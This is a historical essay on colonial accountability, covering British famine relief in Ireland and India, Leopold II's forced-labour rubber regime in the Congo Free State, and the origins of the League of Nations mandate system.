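Ireland was part of the United Kingdom and had 105 members in Parliament, so it was not a colony in the ordinary sense. But London controlled famine relief there, and several of the men responsible for it also worked on India.

Some three million people had lived mainly on potatoes when blight destroyed about a third of the crop in 1845 and nearly all of it in 1846. The prime minister, Robert Peel, secretly bought £100,000 worth of American maize, and officials sold it from public depots in 1846 to hold prices down. Public works gave people money to buy it, and few people starved that season.

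Lord John Russell's government, which took office that summer, left most of the food supply to merchants. Charles Trevelyan, the senior Treasury official who directed relief, had begun his career with the East India Company. The Treasury kept food depots in the far west as a last resort and made them sell at market prices. Elsewhere, the poor were to earn money on public works and buy what merchants brought. By March 1847, more than 700,000 people were working on roads and similar projects. They were usually paid by the task, so the weakest earned the least, and wages often could not feed a family at that winter's prices. Merchants imported a great deal of maize, and in 1847 Ireland imported far more grain than it exported, but most of the maize arrived in the spring, after months of starvation.

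The government then changed course and gave people free cooked food. By July 1847 its soup kitchens were feeding about three million people a day, more than a third of the population. Deaths fell, and the kitchens cost some £1.7 million in total, compared with nearly £5 million for the public works.

The soup kitchens had closed by October 1847. The government had always meant them to last only until the harvest, and that year's potatoes were healthy, but people had planted very few. Relief now came through workhouses and local taxes, and anyone who held more than a quarter of an acre had to give up the land to qualify. About a million people died in the famine, many of them after the kitchens closed. A financial crisis and British taxpayers' hostility made further spending difficult, but the kitchens had shown that the state could feed the Irish poor.

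### Orissa, 1866

The rice harvest in Orissa, on India's east coast, failed in 1865. When local officials asked for imports, the revenue board in Calcutta refused, saying that traders would bring rice there if the market favoured it. In *Were Indian Famines 'Natural' Or 'Manmade'?* (2016), the economic historian Tirthankar Roy, who generally defends the colonial government against the charge of causing famines, agrees that the refusal made this one worse. He writes that officials instead posted notices of rice prices in different markets, hoping to attract traders to the places where prices were highest.

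Traders had few usable roads into Orissa, and the monsoon closed its ports in the summer of 1866. By the time the government changed its mind and tried to import rice, it could not land enough. About a million people died, perhaps a third of the population of the worst districts. Lord Cranborne, who had become secretary of state for India that July, accepted his officials' assurances for two months and later said he had never felt free of blame. He returned to the post as Lord Salisbury in February 1874, when India was already facing another famine.

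### Richard Temple in Bihar and Madras

This famine followed a harvest failure late in 1873 in Bihar, in the north-west of the Bengal province. Richard Temple took charge of relief early in 1874. The government brought in more than 400,000 tons of rice, mostly from Burma, and moved it inland by rail, river and cart. It gave some away, sold some cheaply and used the rest to pay labourers. The Kiplings and India's *Famine*, part of a digital collection of writing from the period, reports very few deaths.

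The relief operation cost more than £6 million and left the government with a large surplus of rice to sell at a loss. It also gave some support to the free traders' argument. George Campbell, who governed Bengal before Temple, saw ships leaving with Bengal rice pass ships arriving with rice from Burma, and he suspected that the government had encouraged the exports by holding down the price. Dreze notes that the exports offset only part of the imports. The official Famine Commission of 1880 complained that "life was preserved, but money was spent profusely". According to the historian Mike Davis, *The Economist* objected that Temple was teaching Indians that the government had a duty to keep them alive.

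In 1876 the monsoon failed across the Deccan plateau in southern India. The Madras government began buying grain, and the central Government of India objected. William Digby, a newspaper editor in Madras, recorded in his *Famine Campaign in Southern India* that a purchase of 30,000 tons was rumoured to be 300,000. The viceroy, Lord Lytton, sent Temple south to restrain spending, and in January 1877 Temple cut the relief wage. According to the Environment & Society Portal's *Government response*, a man received one pound of grain and one anna (a sixteenth of a rupee) for a full day's labour, and women and working children received slightly less. Temple's supporters argued that higher pay would encourage dependence.

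A pound of uncooked rice contains about 1,600 kilocalories, roughly half what a man needs for a day of heavy digging. The anna could buy something more, but how much he got from it depended on that week's prices and whether he had anyone else to feed.

W. R. Cornish, the chief public health officer in Madras, objected at once. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reports that he used his studies of diets in the province's prisons to argue that people normally ate 24 to 48 ounces a day. Temple allowed one pound, or 16 ounces. Cornish wanted a pound and a half of grain, with vegetables and protein. In March the Madras government raised the ration partway, to a pound and a quarter of grain with an ounce and a half of protein, according to *Great Famine of 1876–78*. *A Pound of Rice*, an unsigned column in the Allahabad Pioneer that June, mocked Cornish for blaming every failure of relief on the wage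 cut.

Temple had much less evidence for his own view that many people on relief did not need it. *The Famine*, a report in the Allahabad Pioneer by a correspondent who travelled with him in March, describes officials lining up gangs of labourers at railway stations so that Temple could walk quickly past them while his train waited. The correspondent could see from this that nearly all the labourers came from the poorest labouring families and had nothing to fall back on.

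In the Bombay Presidency, tens of thousands of labourers walked off the relief works in protest, and an Indian association in Poona took up their case. The labourers had no vote, and no court could order a higher ration. Temple announced that the famine was under control. Digby replied that a famine that "leaves one-fourth of the people dead" could hardly be called that. Temple became governor of Bombay in the spring of 1877.

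The Famine Commission later estimated about 5¼ million deaths in British territory alone. The Kiplings and India gives a range of 6 to 10 million for the whole famine. The figures vary because village registers missed many deaths and because historians must decide how many people would have died anyway.

Temple's two famines differed in more than relief policy. Bihar had one bad harvest and was within reach of the port of Calcutta, while the southern famine lasted two years and covered about 257,000 square miles, according to Mongabay-India's *Most famines in South India under British rule due to minor rainfall* (2021). Feeding the south on Bihar's terms would have cost far more. The ration alone also cannot account for all these deaths, since it was in force for only a few months, many of the dead never reached a relief camp, and cholera and malaria killed many others. But Temple had shown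 in Bihar that he knew how to keep people alive. His superiors criticized him for the expense, and three years later he tried to find out how little a labourer could live on.

### How the Famine Codes worked

The Famine Commission of 1880 wrote that helping people in a famine was a "paramount duty" of the state. It wanted rules for relief because officials who improvised usually started too late, when starving people had already begun to wander into towns and die on the roads. The government issued a model code, and each province adapted it.

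In ordinary years, village and district officers reported on crops and prices. Signs of famine included grain prices above 140 per cent of normal, many people leaving home to look for food, and widespread deaths. Officials could open a few public works as a trial to see how many people came. Once the provincial government declared a famine, it had to offer everyone who asked a job close to home, such as building roads or canals, at a cash wage just high enough to live on. People who could not work received free grain, money or meals.

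The Codes kept the old doctrine about trade but filled the gap that Baird Smith had found. The government gave people money, and merchants were then supposed to bring the food. Two of the commissioners, James Caird and H. E. Sullivan, dissented and asked for large public grain stores as well.

The commissioners still worried that people would claim relief they did not need, so they wanted what they called a self-acting test, a condition unpleasant enough that only the needy would accept it. Dreze describes how officials tried several such tests.

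| Test | What people had to do for relief | What officials found |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Travel far from home | People left home only when they were already weak |
| Residence | Live in a poorhouse or at the works | Some people died rather than go |
| Cooked food | Eat in a public kitchen, often against caste rules | Hard to organize for large numbers, and later judged unreliable |
| Labour | Do hard physical work for a subsistence wage | Attendance followed need, and rose or fell with the wage |

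The Commission asked officials in Madras whether to force starving people into relief camps. A Mr Weekes replied in the *Compilation of Replies to Questions Circulated by The Famines Commission* that he would use "gentle pressure" on those who stayed in their villages from "indecision, despair, apathy, ignorance", and compel anyone found wandering. People who refused to enter a camp may also have had good reasons, such as the risk of cholera. The later commissions respected this reluctance and told officials to bring the work to the villages.

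The new rules seem to have saved many lives. Between 1880 and 1896, officials mostly stopped local crop failures from becoming famines. In one district of Bihar, the death rate was unusually low for most of the official famine period in 1906–07. In 1914, Loveday's *The History and Economics of Indian Famines* described a modern Indian famine as a temporary dislocation of employment.

But millions died in the famines of 1896–97 and 1899–1900. Dreze blames very low relief wages, which left people too weak to resist disease, and the government's continued refusal to interfere with trade. The harvest had failed across most of the country, so there may not have been enough grain for merchants to move. The government still allowed exports, and it announced in 1897 that it would do "infinitely more harm than good" if it bought or imported grain itself.

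### Why officials did not use the Code in Bengal in 1943

A provincial government had to declare a famine before the full Famine Code applied, and starving people could not force it to. Bengal's government never declared a famine in 1943, and between two and three million people died.

Japan conquered Burma in 1942 and cut off its rice. The British removed rice and boats from coastal Bengal to keep them from an invading army, a cyclone hit the coast that October, and other Indian provinces restricted grain exports. Military spending pushed up prices. The authorities gave priority to Calcutta's factories and essential workers, while the government in London repeatedly refused to provide enough ships for grain imports. Dreze writes that officials deliberately ignored the Famine Code "for political reasons". Thomas Rutherford, the acting governor, told the viceroy in October 1943 that they had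 not applied it because they did not have the food for the rations it required. They opened some relief works and kitchens, but too late and on too small a scale. The officials bound by the Code also decided whether it applied, and they did not follow it when doing so would have been most expensive.

The economist Amartya Sen, who had seen the famine as a child, argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that Bengal had not suffered an exceptional shortage of food. By his estimate, the supply in 1943 was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years, and was higher than in 1941, when there had been no famine. He attributed the deaths to a loss of what he called entitlements, meaning the food that a person can lawfully obtain by growing it, buying it with wages or goods, or receiving it from the state. Rural labourers, fishermen and craftsmen suffered most because the price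 of rice rose much faster than their earnings, so they could not buy enough even where it was on sale. People in Calcutta with ration cards were largely safe.

Other scholars think Sen underestimated the shortage. Mark Tauger points to brown spot, a fungal disease that attacked the rice harvested at the end of 1942. Cormac Ó Gráda also finds a real fall in supply, and argues that Sen overstates hoarding by merchants. These criticisms weaken Sen's estimate, but his entitlement analysis still explains why labourers died in a shortage that clerks survived.

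Drought probably did not cause the Bengal famine of 1943. *Drought and Famine in India, 1870-2016* (2019), by Vimal Mishra and colleagues, used weather records and simulations to reconstruct soil moisture. It linked five of six major famines to drought but found no such link for 1943. Al Jazeera's *Churchill’s policies to blame for 1943 Bengal famine* (2019) reports that rainfall in the region was above normal from June to September 1943, and quotes Mishra blaming the famine on "complete policy failure". That conclusion goes further than his evidence, because most of the rice that people needed in those months had grown the year before, and soil moisture cannot show whether a fungus had damaged it.

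### Did railways end famine?

Indian nationalists complained that railways carried grain away from hungry districts. The government thought they would bring it in. Burgess and Donaldson (2009), in *Can Openness Mitigate the Effects of Weather Shocks?*, tested both claims on British districts from 1875 to 1919. They gave every district a famine score for each year, from 0 (normal) to 3 (severe famine), and estimated this relationship:

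famine severity = district effect + year effect + a × rain + b × railway + c × (rain × railway) + error

The district and year effects account for places that were always poor and years that were bad everywhere. If lack of rain causes famine, more rain means less famine, so a is negative. If railways protect a district from drought, c is positive and cancels some of the effect of rain. The estimated c was positive and large enough to cancel most of that effect. The result also held in a version that let the effect of rain change steadily over time for other reasons, such as better public health.

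Burgess and Donaldson (2012), in *Can Openness to Trade Reduce Income Volatility?*, studied prices and registered deaths between 1861 and 1930. Their estimates imply that an unusually dry growing season (one standard deviation below the mean) raised a crop's local price by about a quarter before the railway arrived, and by less than 1 per cent afterwards. The effect of rainfall on death rates also became very small.

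This is good evidence that railways protected people on average, and it partly vindicates the officials who trusted trade. Burgess and Donaldson admit that trains may also have helped by moving workers or relief supplies. Railways were not enough to prevent starvation in 1877, when Temple could inspect starving labourers from a train. Sweeney, in *Indian Railways and Famine 1875-1914*, doubts their value against famine, because they failed to prevent sharp rises in grain prices and did nothing about the underlying poverty. By 1902 India had spent £226 million on railways and £24 million on irrigation, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *Infrastructure and railroads*.

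### Mike Davis and Tirthankar Roy

Mike Davis's *Late Victorian Holocausts* (2001) is the best-known indictment of British policy. Davis accepts that El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, helped cause the great droughts. But he argues that British rule had left peasants more vulnerable to them, and that officials turned drought into mass death through their faith in markets and determination to save money.

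Roy replies that a theory of Indian famines must explain why they ended as well as why they happened. Deaths from famine fell sharply after 1900, though India was still a colony and still had droughts, so he concludes that colonialism cannot have been the cause. He puts more weight on how little the state was able to do. Taxes came to only about 3 per cent of national income in 1931. A revenue officer might visit a few dozen villages, fewer in the monsoon, and often learned that a crop had failed only when starving people appeared on the roads. Roy's *Colonialism did not cause the Indian famines* adds that 1877 was the driest year in more than a century of records, with rainfall 30 per cent below average, and that the wetter north escaped the great Deccan famines though it had the same rulers. His later *Famines in India* argues that lack of water mattered even more than lack of food, because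 people had to drink from contaminated sources.

Roy is right that Davis needs to explain the improvement after 1900. But a government can change its policy without ceasing to be colonial, and the Famine Codes, which Roy himself counts among the lessons the Raj learned, were such a change. His test counts against the claim that any colonial government must produce famines, but much less against the claim that particular decisions killed people.

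Davis and Roy also disagree about grain exports. Davis treats them as evidence of a system that put markets before lives. Roy relies on the economist Martin Ravallion, who found in 1987 that exports generally fell after bad harvests, which helped steady the supply at home. Even if that was the usual pattern, exporting grain in 1877 or 1897 may still have done harm.

Lack of capacity explains much of why officials were slow to find out that people were starving, but it does not explain Temple's ration. By early 1877, the government knew about the famine, had labourers on its works and had Cornish's figures, yet it chose the lower wage. In Orissa, in Ireland and in the 1890s, officials also refused some measures on principle before they could have known whether those measures would work.

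### Famine and democracy

Sen later argued that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press, because reporters make hunger hard to conceal and governments that let voters starve expect to lose office. India has had no famine on the scale of 1943 since independence. In China, where officials could hide the famine and citizens could not vote them out, tens of millions of people died between 1959 and 1961.

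Roy objects that the great peacetime famines had stopped decades before Indian democracy began. *Drought and Famine in India, 1870–2016* partly supports both sides, since three of the five major droughts that caused no famine came after independence and two under British rule. Bengal in 1943 is also a difficult case for Sen, because it had an elected provincial ministry. But relatively few Bengalis could vote, the government censored the press in wartime, and the voters had no power over the governor, the viceroy or the cabinet in London. Ireland's 105 members of Parliament could not keep the soup kitchens open, because they were a minority in a House of Commons elected mostly by British voters.

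Accountability therefore cannot explain the whole decline of famine, but its importance is clearer in what happened to the Codes after independence. Dreze finds that Indian governments after 1947 kept most of the British relief system but were more willing to trade in grain themselves, and that political pressure increasingly forced them to act when famine threatened. When Maharashtra, in western India, had three years of drought in the early 1970s, its relief works employed nearly five million people at their peak. Even with this relief, Ó Gráda estimates that 130,000 people died there.

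## The Congo Free State, 1885–1908

King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State without a parliament, whereas British officials in India and Ireland answered to one, though the starving could not vote it out. He held the territory, more than seventy times the size of Belgium, as his personal possession and never went there. He obtained it by promising other governments that he would end the slave trade in central Africa and keep the country open to merchants of every nation. He then used forced labour to extract its ivory and rubber.

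### How Leopold acquired a state

Leopold wanted a colony but could not persuade Belgium's politicians to pay for one, so he sought one as a private individual. In 1876 he invited explorers and geographers to Brussels and founded an association to explore and civilize central Africa, with himself as president. From 1879 the explorer Henry Morton Stanley built stations for him along the Congo River. Stanley and his men also collected treaties from hundreds of chiefs, who put their marks to documents they could not read.

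The United States recognized the association's flag in April 1884, and France dropped its objections in return for first refusal if Leopold ever gave the territory up. Lowes and Montero (2021) write in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* that Britain, France and Germany accepted his claim to avoid a conflict with one another.

Fourteen states met in Berlin from November 1884 to February 1885, with no African delegates. Leopold gained the Congo through separate agreements in which governments recognized his association, not through the conference itself. The association then accepted the conference's treaty, the *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa* (1885). The Act opened the Congo basin to the trade of all nations, forbade its rulers to grant trading monopolies and banned the slave trade there. In Article 6, the powers bound themselves "to watch over the preservation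 of the native tribes" and to care for their moral and material well-being.

The Berlin Act gave nobody the job of checking that a sovereign power kept its promises under Article 6. An international commission for navigation on the river was to supervise these principles only where no power was sovereign. Leopold became sovereign in 1885, so he was outside its supervision, and the powers never set up the commission anyway. The Act did include a complaints procedure for anyone wronged by an employee of the commission, who could go to his country's consul, and the consul could bring the case before the commission. The people of the Congo had no consul, and only another government could object if Leopold broke Article 6.

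### From "vacant" land to rubber quotas

The new state lost money in its first years. Leopold declared all vacant land state property in 1885, and in 1891 and 1892 he extended the claim to the raw materials on it. Officials counted almost everything outside the villages and their gardens as vacant, including forests where people hunted and gathered. A man who collected rubber near his village and sold it to a passing trader was now selling the state's property. In a note of 1903, the Congo government still maintained that trade was free "so far as it is legitimate".

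Leopold kept some of this land under direct state management and some as a Crown Domain for himself. He granted other parts as concessions, where a company had exclusive rights to extract goods and could use force to do it. In 1892, when the pneumatic tyre was raising demand for rubber, he granted two large concessions in the north to the Anglo-Belgian India Rubber Company (ABIR) and Anversoise. Lowes and Montero report that Leopold was the majority shareholder in both. Other accounts say half the shares were in the state's name, which made little practical difference because Leopold owned the state.

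A company would open a post under one or two European agents, who counted the adult men in the surrounding villages. Each man then owed a tax of about 4 kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks. The rubber came from a wild vine that was easily damaged, so men had to walk farther as they used up the vines near home. Around Baringa, in ABIR's concession, men spent about 21 days a month in the forest. A law of November 1903 limited the labour tax to forty hours a month.

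The state and the companies paid for what they collected, but at prices they set themselves. Roger Casement, the British consul, travelled up the river in 1903. His report, republished by Project Gutenberg, describes a tax in gum copal, a tree resin, at the village of Montaka. He calculated that the village's 150 householders delivered about 6½ tons a year, worth some £364, and received about £10 between them. Each man's share was 1s. 4d., the local price of a full-grown chicken.

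The state's own instructions of 1896 required officials to pay at least the value of the labour, and required an inspector to check that they did. When Casement visited the government store meant to supply these payments, he found a few hundred pieces of old cotton cloth worth perhaps £15. Villagers, who wore almost no clothes, told him that officials paid them in shirt buttons and sewing thread when cloth ran short.

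The Congo government's 1903 note described the tax as part of an "educational mission" and added that responsible governments could not defend "the right of the inferior races to be idle". Mill had also put steady work among the first lessons that a despot should teach. But the Congo government sold the product of this work in Antwerp, about 5,000 tons of rubber a year, and no amount of work would complete the supposed education.

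### Why nobody in Brussels had to order the killing

The agents' pay depended on what they collected. According to Adam Hochschild's *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998), an agent who bought ivory for 8 francs a kilo received 6 per cent of its European price, while one who paid only 4 francs received 10 per cent. If a kilo sold for 20 francs in Europe, the agent would earn 1.20 francs if he had paid 8 and 2 francs if he had paid 4, so he had a reason to make people sell for less. Agents in the rubber concessions also earned more when they sent in more rubber.

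One or two Europeans could not watch hundreds of men in a forest, so agents held the men's wives in "hostage houses" with little food until their husbands brought in the rubber. They also imprisoned chiefs, 44 of them around a single post in July 1902. State officials used the same method to collect food. One told Casement that he used to flog men from villages that fell short, but now detained one man for every ten missing rations of fish. Casement could find no law that allowed the detentions.

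Armed sentries enforced the quotas. Lowes and Montero estimate that 25 to 80 men with rifles guarded a new post, and that another 65 to 100 with muzzle-loading guns lived in the villages around it. The companies recruited sentries from other parts of the Congo because outsiders were more willing to use violence. In each village the head sentry, or *kapita*, gathered a bodyguard, made the elders carry rubbish alongside slaves, and took their wives and daughters. A soldier near the river town of Coquilhatville told Casement that he kept re-enlisting because his own village was under the rubber tax and he preferred "to be with the hunters rather than with the hunted".

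The most notorious practice began as a way to save ammunition. Officers suspected soldiers and sentries of wasting cartridges, for example on hunting, so they demanded a severed human hand for each one fired. A hand did not prove that the victim had resisted or was even dead, so a sentry who had missed, or had shot an antelope, could account for the cartridge by mutilating a living person. At Lake Mantumba, Casement met a boy of 11 or 12 who had lain still, wounded but conscious, while a soldier cut off his hand. ABIR supplied one of its posts with 17,600 rifle cartridges in 1903.

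These rules made violence profitable without requiring anyone to order a death. An agent gained from every extra kilo of rubber and lost almost nothing when a man died, because the survivors still owed the village's tax. Casement found that officials had last counted many villages years earlier, so fewer people had to meet demands set for a larger population. They fell short, and the sentries punished them. Lowes and Montero add that the Congo was about to face competition from rubber plantations elsewhere, which gave the companies a reason to take what they could quickly. The company's managers in Europe saw mainly the rubber and the profits.

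Some officers ordered massacres. Léon Fiévez, who governed the Equator district in the 1890s, boasted that he had obtained food supplies by having a hundred heads cut off. But the violence did not depend on men like him, because commissions gave ordinary agents reasons to take hostages and send out sentries. The lack of a written order does not clear Leopold, since missionaries had told him about the killings by the mid-1890s and he left the quotas and commissions in place.

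### The Commission for the Protection of the Natives

In September 1896, after reports of severed hands had reached the European press, Leopold responded to the missionaries by appointing three Catholic and three Protestant missionaries to a Commission for the Protection of the Natives. They could report abuses to the authorities but could not stop them or punish anyone. They lived far apart, and none worked in the main rubber districts. Their missions also depended on the state for land and permits. The commission met only twice, never with all its members, but its creation quietened critics in Britain for several years.

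Villagers who complained to local officials could be punished or ignored. One man told Casement that an official had kept his canoe, then showed him the marks of a whip and said, "If I complained I should only get more of these." Near Coquilhatville, a young chief had asked several officials, including the law officer, to come and see that his people could not meet their quota, but none came. His eight households supplied goods worth about 6,864 francs a year and were paid 1,108 francs for them, and he had pawned his nephew to pay a fine.

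Complaints occasionally had some effect. Late in 1900, an officer led soldiers through fourteen small villages that had been slow to deliver goats and chickens, and they killed sixteen people. An inspector deplored the raid and sent a commissioner, who paid the villages about a quarter of what they had claimed. The money reportedly came from a fine on the officer. He stayed in charge of the district for some time and then moved to another post nearby.

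### How outsiders found out

George Washington Williams, a Black American historian and Civil War veteran, went to the Congo in 1890 expecting to admire it. In July he wrote an open letter to Leopold from Stanley Falls. He accused the king's agents of tricking chiefs out of their land, burning villages to get food, and trading slaves in a state founded to end slavery. He asked for an international commission to investigate. Leopold's supporters attacked his character, and he died the following year, at 41. His letter predates the rubber boom, so it shows that forced labour and violence did not begin with the concessions.

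Missionaries who lived among the villagers provided most of the evidence over the next decade. In May 1904 a man named Nsala came to the mission at Baringa with the severed hand and foot of his five-year-old daughter. ABIR guards had killed her, her mother and a boy because the village's rubber was not ready. Alice Seeley Harris, a missionary's wife, photographed him looking at the hand and foot, and reformers showed her pictures to audiences in Britain and America.

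Edmund Dene Morel worked out the same thing from shipping records. He was a clerk for the Liverpool line that carried the Congo's cargo, and in the late 1890s he noticed that ships reached Antwerp full of rubber and ivory but went back with few trade goods and many guns and cartridges. Villagers in the Congo hardly used European money, and the ships carried far too little cloth or metal to pay them for the rubber, so Morel concluded that someone was forcing them to collect it. He left his job in 1901 to campaign full time.

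His reasoning was sound, but it could not show how the force worked. Casement's journey supplied that evidence. Casement had known the river in 1887 and could see what had changed. Lukolela had shrunk from about 5,000 people to fewer than 600, and at several villages everyone ran into the forest at the sight of his steamer. He did not at first believe what refugees from the Crown Domain told him, and he kept asking until other witnesses confirmed their accounts. His report is harder to dismiss because it also praised the railway, the well-kept stations and the suppression of open slave dealing, and named sleeping sickness as a prominent cause of depopulation.

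The British government published the report in February 1904, with many names replaced by letters. The Congo government disputed much of it. In March, with Casement's encouragement, Morel founded the Congo Reform Association, which organized mass meetings and pressed Britain to act on the Berlin Act. Leopold's defenders replied that British merchants wanted the Congo for themselves. British traders did have an interest, since the monopolies excluded them, but that didn't affect whether the witnesses were telling the truth.

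### The Commission of Inquiry and annexation

Under British pressure, Leopold appointed a Commission of Inquiry in July 1904. Its members were a senior Belgian prosecutor, the president of the Congo's own appeal court and a Swiss jurist. Arthur Conan Doyle complained in *The Crime of the Congo* (1909) that they had no power to punish anyone. But they could compel witnesses to appear, and they spent four and a half months in Africa.

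Hundreds of people came to testify, many of them African. A chief named Lontulu laid 110 twigs in front of the commissioners, naming with each one a member of his people who had died for rubber. Macalpine (1906), in *Abstract of the Report of the Commission of Enquiry into the Administration*, records that some who testified at Baringa were later seized and deported, supposedly for bringing in too little rubber.

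The commissioners reported in the autumn of 1905 and confirmed most of what Casement had described. Their report, in a passage Conan Doyle quotes, says a rubber collector could spend barely two or three days at home before the next demand, in "flagrant violation" of the forty-hour law. They also criticized the Catholic missions, finding that many of the supposed orphans on Jesuit farms were not orphans. François (2007), in *De onderzoekscommissie voor Congo (1904-1905) en de missies van de jezuïeten*, quotes a young Jesuit who wrote within days that his colleagues expected to lose the farms. In London, The Spectator's *The Congo Report* (1905) found it inconceivable that anyone could still think the abuses were over or the British campaign ignoble. Leopold had chosen the commissioners himself, so his supporters could not easily dismiss their findings.

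The commissioners published no testimony, however, and they accepted more of the state's reasoning than the reformers did. They thought that Africans were naturally lazy and that compulsory work was good for them. They reasoned that because the state owned the vacant land, people had no property to tax, so the state could tax only their labour. They recommended getting rid of the sentries and taking the power of compulsion away from the companies. Macalpine, who chaired the Baptist Missionary Society's committee, noticed that although they had written that a labour tax should serve only the purposes of government, they did not propose to stop the ruler from collecting it for his own profit.

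The Crown Domain published no accounts, but the Belgian law professor Félicien Cattier estimated in 1906 that it had made a profit of at least 70 million francs in ten years. He traced more than 18 million of this to property purchases in just two Belgian districts. Other money went into a palace at Laeken and a triumphal arch in Brussels.

Cattier's book and the Commission's report turned many Belgians against Leopold's rule, and Belgium annexed the Congo on 15 November 1908. It took on about 110 million francs of the Congo state's debts and promised 45.5 million to finish Leopold's building projects, plus 50 million to the king in gratitude for his sacrifices. In August of that year, Leopold's staff had spent eight days burning the state's archives.

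### How many people died

Nobody counted the population before 1885, so anyone estimating it has to work backwards from a later figure. Hochschild started with a Belgian count of about 10 million in 1924. A Belgian commission had judged in 1919 that the population had fallen by half since the conquest, and the historian Jan Vansina reached a similar view from local evidence. If half the population had been lost, it had once been about 20 million, but that figure depends heavily on the assumed share lost.

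| Assumed fall in population | Implied earlier population | Implied loss |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 20 million | 10 million |
| One quarter | 13.3 million | 3.3 million |
| One tenth | 11.1 million | 1.1 million |

Early observers mostly travelled along rivers and through rubber districts, where the losses were probably heaviest, so even if the population halved there, it may not have halved across the whole country. Vansina later re-examined the Kuba region in the south and concluded that its population had grown until about 1900 and then fallen by roughly a quarter, mainly through disease. The demographer Jean-Paul Sanderson projected mid-century census data backwards, using assumptions about birth and death rates. His central estimate of the loss is a little over one million, though less favourable assumptions give several million. A weakness of his method is that it relies on guesses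 about these rates in the years when they were most abnormal.

All these figures measure a fall in population rather than a number of killings. They include deaths from hunger, exhaustion, smallpox and sleeping sickness, as well as children who were never born because men were in the forest and women in hostage houses. Local figures can also count people who fled as dead. Casement describes how most of the 5,000 people on the south shore of Stanley Pool had crossed to French territory in a single night. Lowes and Montero give a figure of 10 million deaths and at one point attribute it to the brutality of rubber collection, which is more than the evidence can support. But the deaths from disease were partly a result of the regime, because hunger weakened people, and soldiers, porters and refugees spread infections. The loss almost certainly exceeded a million, but nobody can now say by how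 much.

### What the concessions left behind

Lowes and Montero used the borders of the ABIR and Anversoise concessions to measure the damage a century later. Leopold's officials had drawn these borders around river basins, before Europeans knew much about the interior. Villages just inside and just outside should therefore have been similar before 1892, and the researchers found no significant differences at the border in rainfall, soil, disease risk or, for the groups with records, earlier population density. They then compared people living near the borders in national health surveys from 2007 and 2014:

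outcome = constant + g × inside + distance trend on each side + age, sex and other controls + error

Here "inside" is 1 for a village within a former concession and 0 otherwise. The distance trends allow for gradual change across the region, so g measures the jump at the border.

People just inside the border had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling than people just outside it, where the average was five. They were also about a quarter less wealthy, and both women and children were shorter for their age. The estimates are imprecise because the sample has only 85 survey locations within 100 kilometres of the border. For schooling, the conventional margin of error runs from about 0.2 to 2.6 years. But the gap remained when the researchers left out places within 10 kilometres of the border, and it was larger than the gaps at the edges of most other big river basins in the country. Places that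 had produced more rubber were also worse off. Migration is harder to rule out as an explanation, because nobody recorded who fled during the rubber years.

The comparison also probably understates the harm Leopold's rule did to the region, because the difference at the border measures only the additional harm done by the concessions. Villages outside the two concessions were still in his state, and people at Lake Mantumba, for example, suffered severely under officials who collected rubber directly.

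To find out why the effect had lasted, Lowes and Montero surveyed 520 people in 2015 in Gemena, a town near the Anversoise border where families came from villages on both sides. Chiefs in villages inside the old concession were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected than those outside it, and took responsibility for fewer services, such as maintaining roads and settling disputes. The researchers suggest that the companies replaced uncooperative chiefs with compliant ones, whose families went on ruling. Hereditary rule predated the concessions, however. The researchers' historical data show that nearly all the groups on both sides had already chosen headmen by descent, so villages outside seem to have moved towards elections since then, while those inside mostly did not.

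People whose families came from inside the concessions also reported trusting others more and feeling closer to them, and were more likely to say that income should be shared. In one experiment, where participants decided how much of another player's earnings to take, they took about 5 percentage points more than other participants did. When they could give away their own money, they gave no more than anyone else. Lowes and Montero think that people learned to rely on each other when chiefs could no longer protect them, and that this may have made it easier for bad chiefs to stay in office. This is plausible given the history, but the survey cannot show whether the trust or the bad chiefs came first.

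### Belgian rule and what Belgium has acknowledged

Annexation put the Congo under a minister who answered to the Belgian parliament. By 1912 the government had reopened the country to private trade in stages and replaced the rubber tax with a money tax. Britain recognized the annexation in 1913, and Morel wound up his association. He and his supporters deserve much of the credit, but the rubber terror was already ending because the companies had nearly exhausted the wild vines in the upper Congo by 1905. ABIR and Anversoise withdrew in 1906, two years before Belgium took over.

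The state kept the land it had declared vacant and went on forcing people to work. Officials made villagers grow cotton and other cash crops, conscripted labour heavily during the world wars, and used the whip into the 1950s. They also ran campaigns against sleeping sickness, and missions opened many schools. Congolese people could not vote for any public body until the first town elections in 1957, shortly before Belgium began to plan seriously for independence.

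In June 2020, King Philippe expressed his deepest regrets for the violence of Leopold's state and the suffering under Belgian rule. He repeated them in Kinshasa in 2022 but did not apologize. A Belgian parliamentary commission on the colonial past broke up that December because its members could not agree on an apology.

Belgium has gone further over mixed-race children, whom colonial officials took from their African mothers and placed in religious institutions. Prime Minister Charles Michel apologized to them in 2019. In December 2024 the Brussels Court of Appeal ruled that the state had committed a crime against humanity by abducting five girls in the late 1940s and early 1950s, and awarded each of the women €50,000. They had lost three years earlier in a lower court, which reasoned that nobody at the time had regarded the policy as a crime.

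## League of Nations mandates and the commission that supervised them

Under the Berlin Act, nobody had the job of checking how Leopold ruled the Congo. In 1919 the victors of the First World War set up supervision for the territories they had taken from Germany and the Ottoman Empire. Seven governments ruled these territories as mandates, and each had to report every year to the League of Nations. A panel of experts at the League, the Permanent Mandates Commission, read each report and questioned an official about it.

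### The bargain between annexation and self-determination

Allied armies already held the territories, and several governments meant to keep them. Australia, New Zealand and South Africa wanted to annex the German colonies they had conquered, and Britain and France had agreed in 1916 how to divide much of the Ottoman Middle East. But the Russian revolutionaries had called for a peace without annexations, and President Woodrow Wilson had promised that the interests of colonial populations would count equally with the claims of governments. The British Labour Party wanted to hand all of tropical Africa to an international authority, which would govern it as one state with its own staff and spend all the revenue there.

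Jan Smuts, a South African general and minister, offered a compromise in a pamphlet of December 1918. He thought that officials drawn from many nations would not work loyally together, and that joint rule over a people led to "paralysis tempered by intrigue". He proposed that the League instead appoint one state to govern each territory on its behalf. That state would follow a written charter, take no private advantage from its position and remain under the League's control, and the people could appeal to the League against a gross breach. Smuts did not intend the plan for the German colonies, one of which his own country wanted. *The Mandates System* (1945), written for the League by its official P. M. Anker, quotes him as saying that they were "inhabited by barbarians" who could not possibly govern themselves. Wilson liked the plan and extended it to the German colonies.

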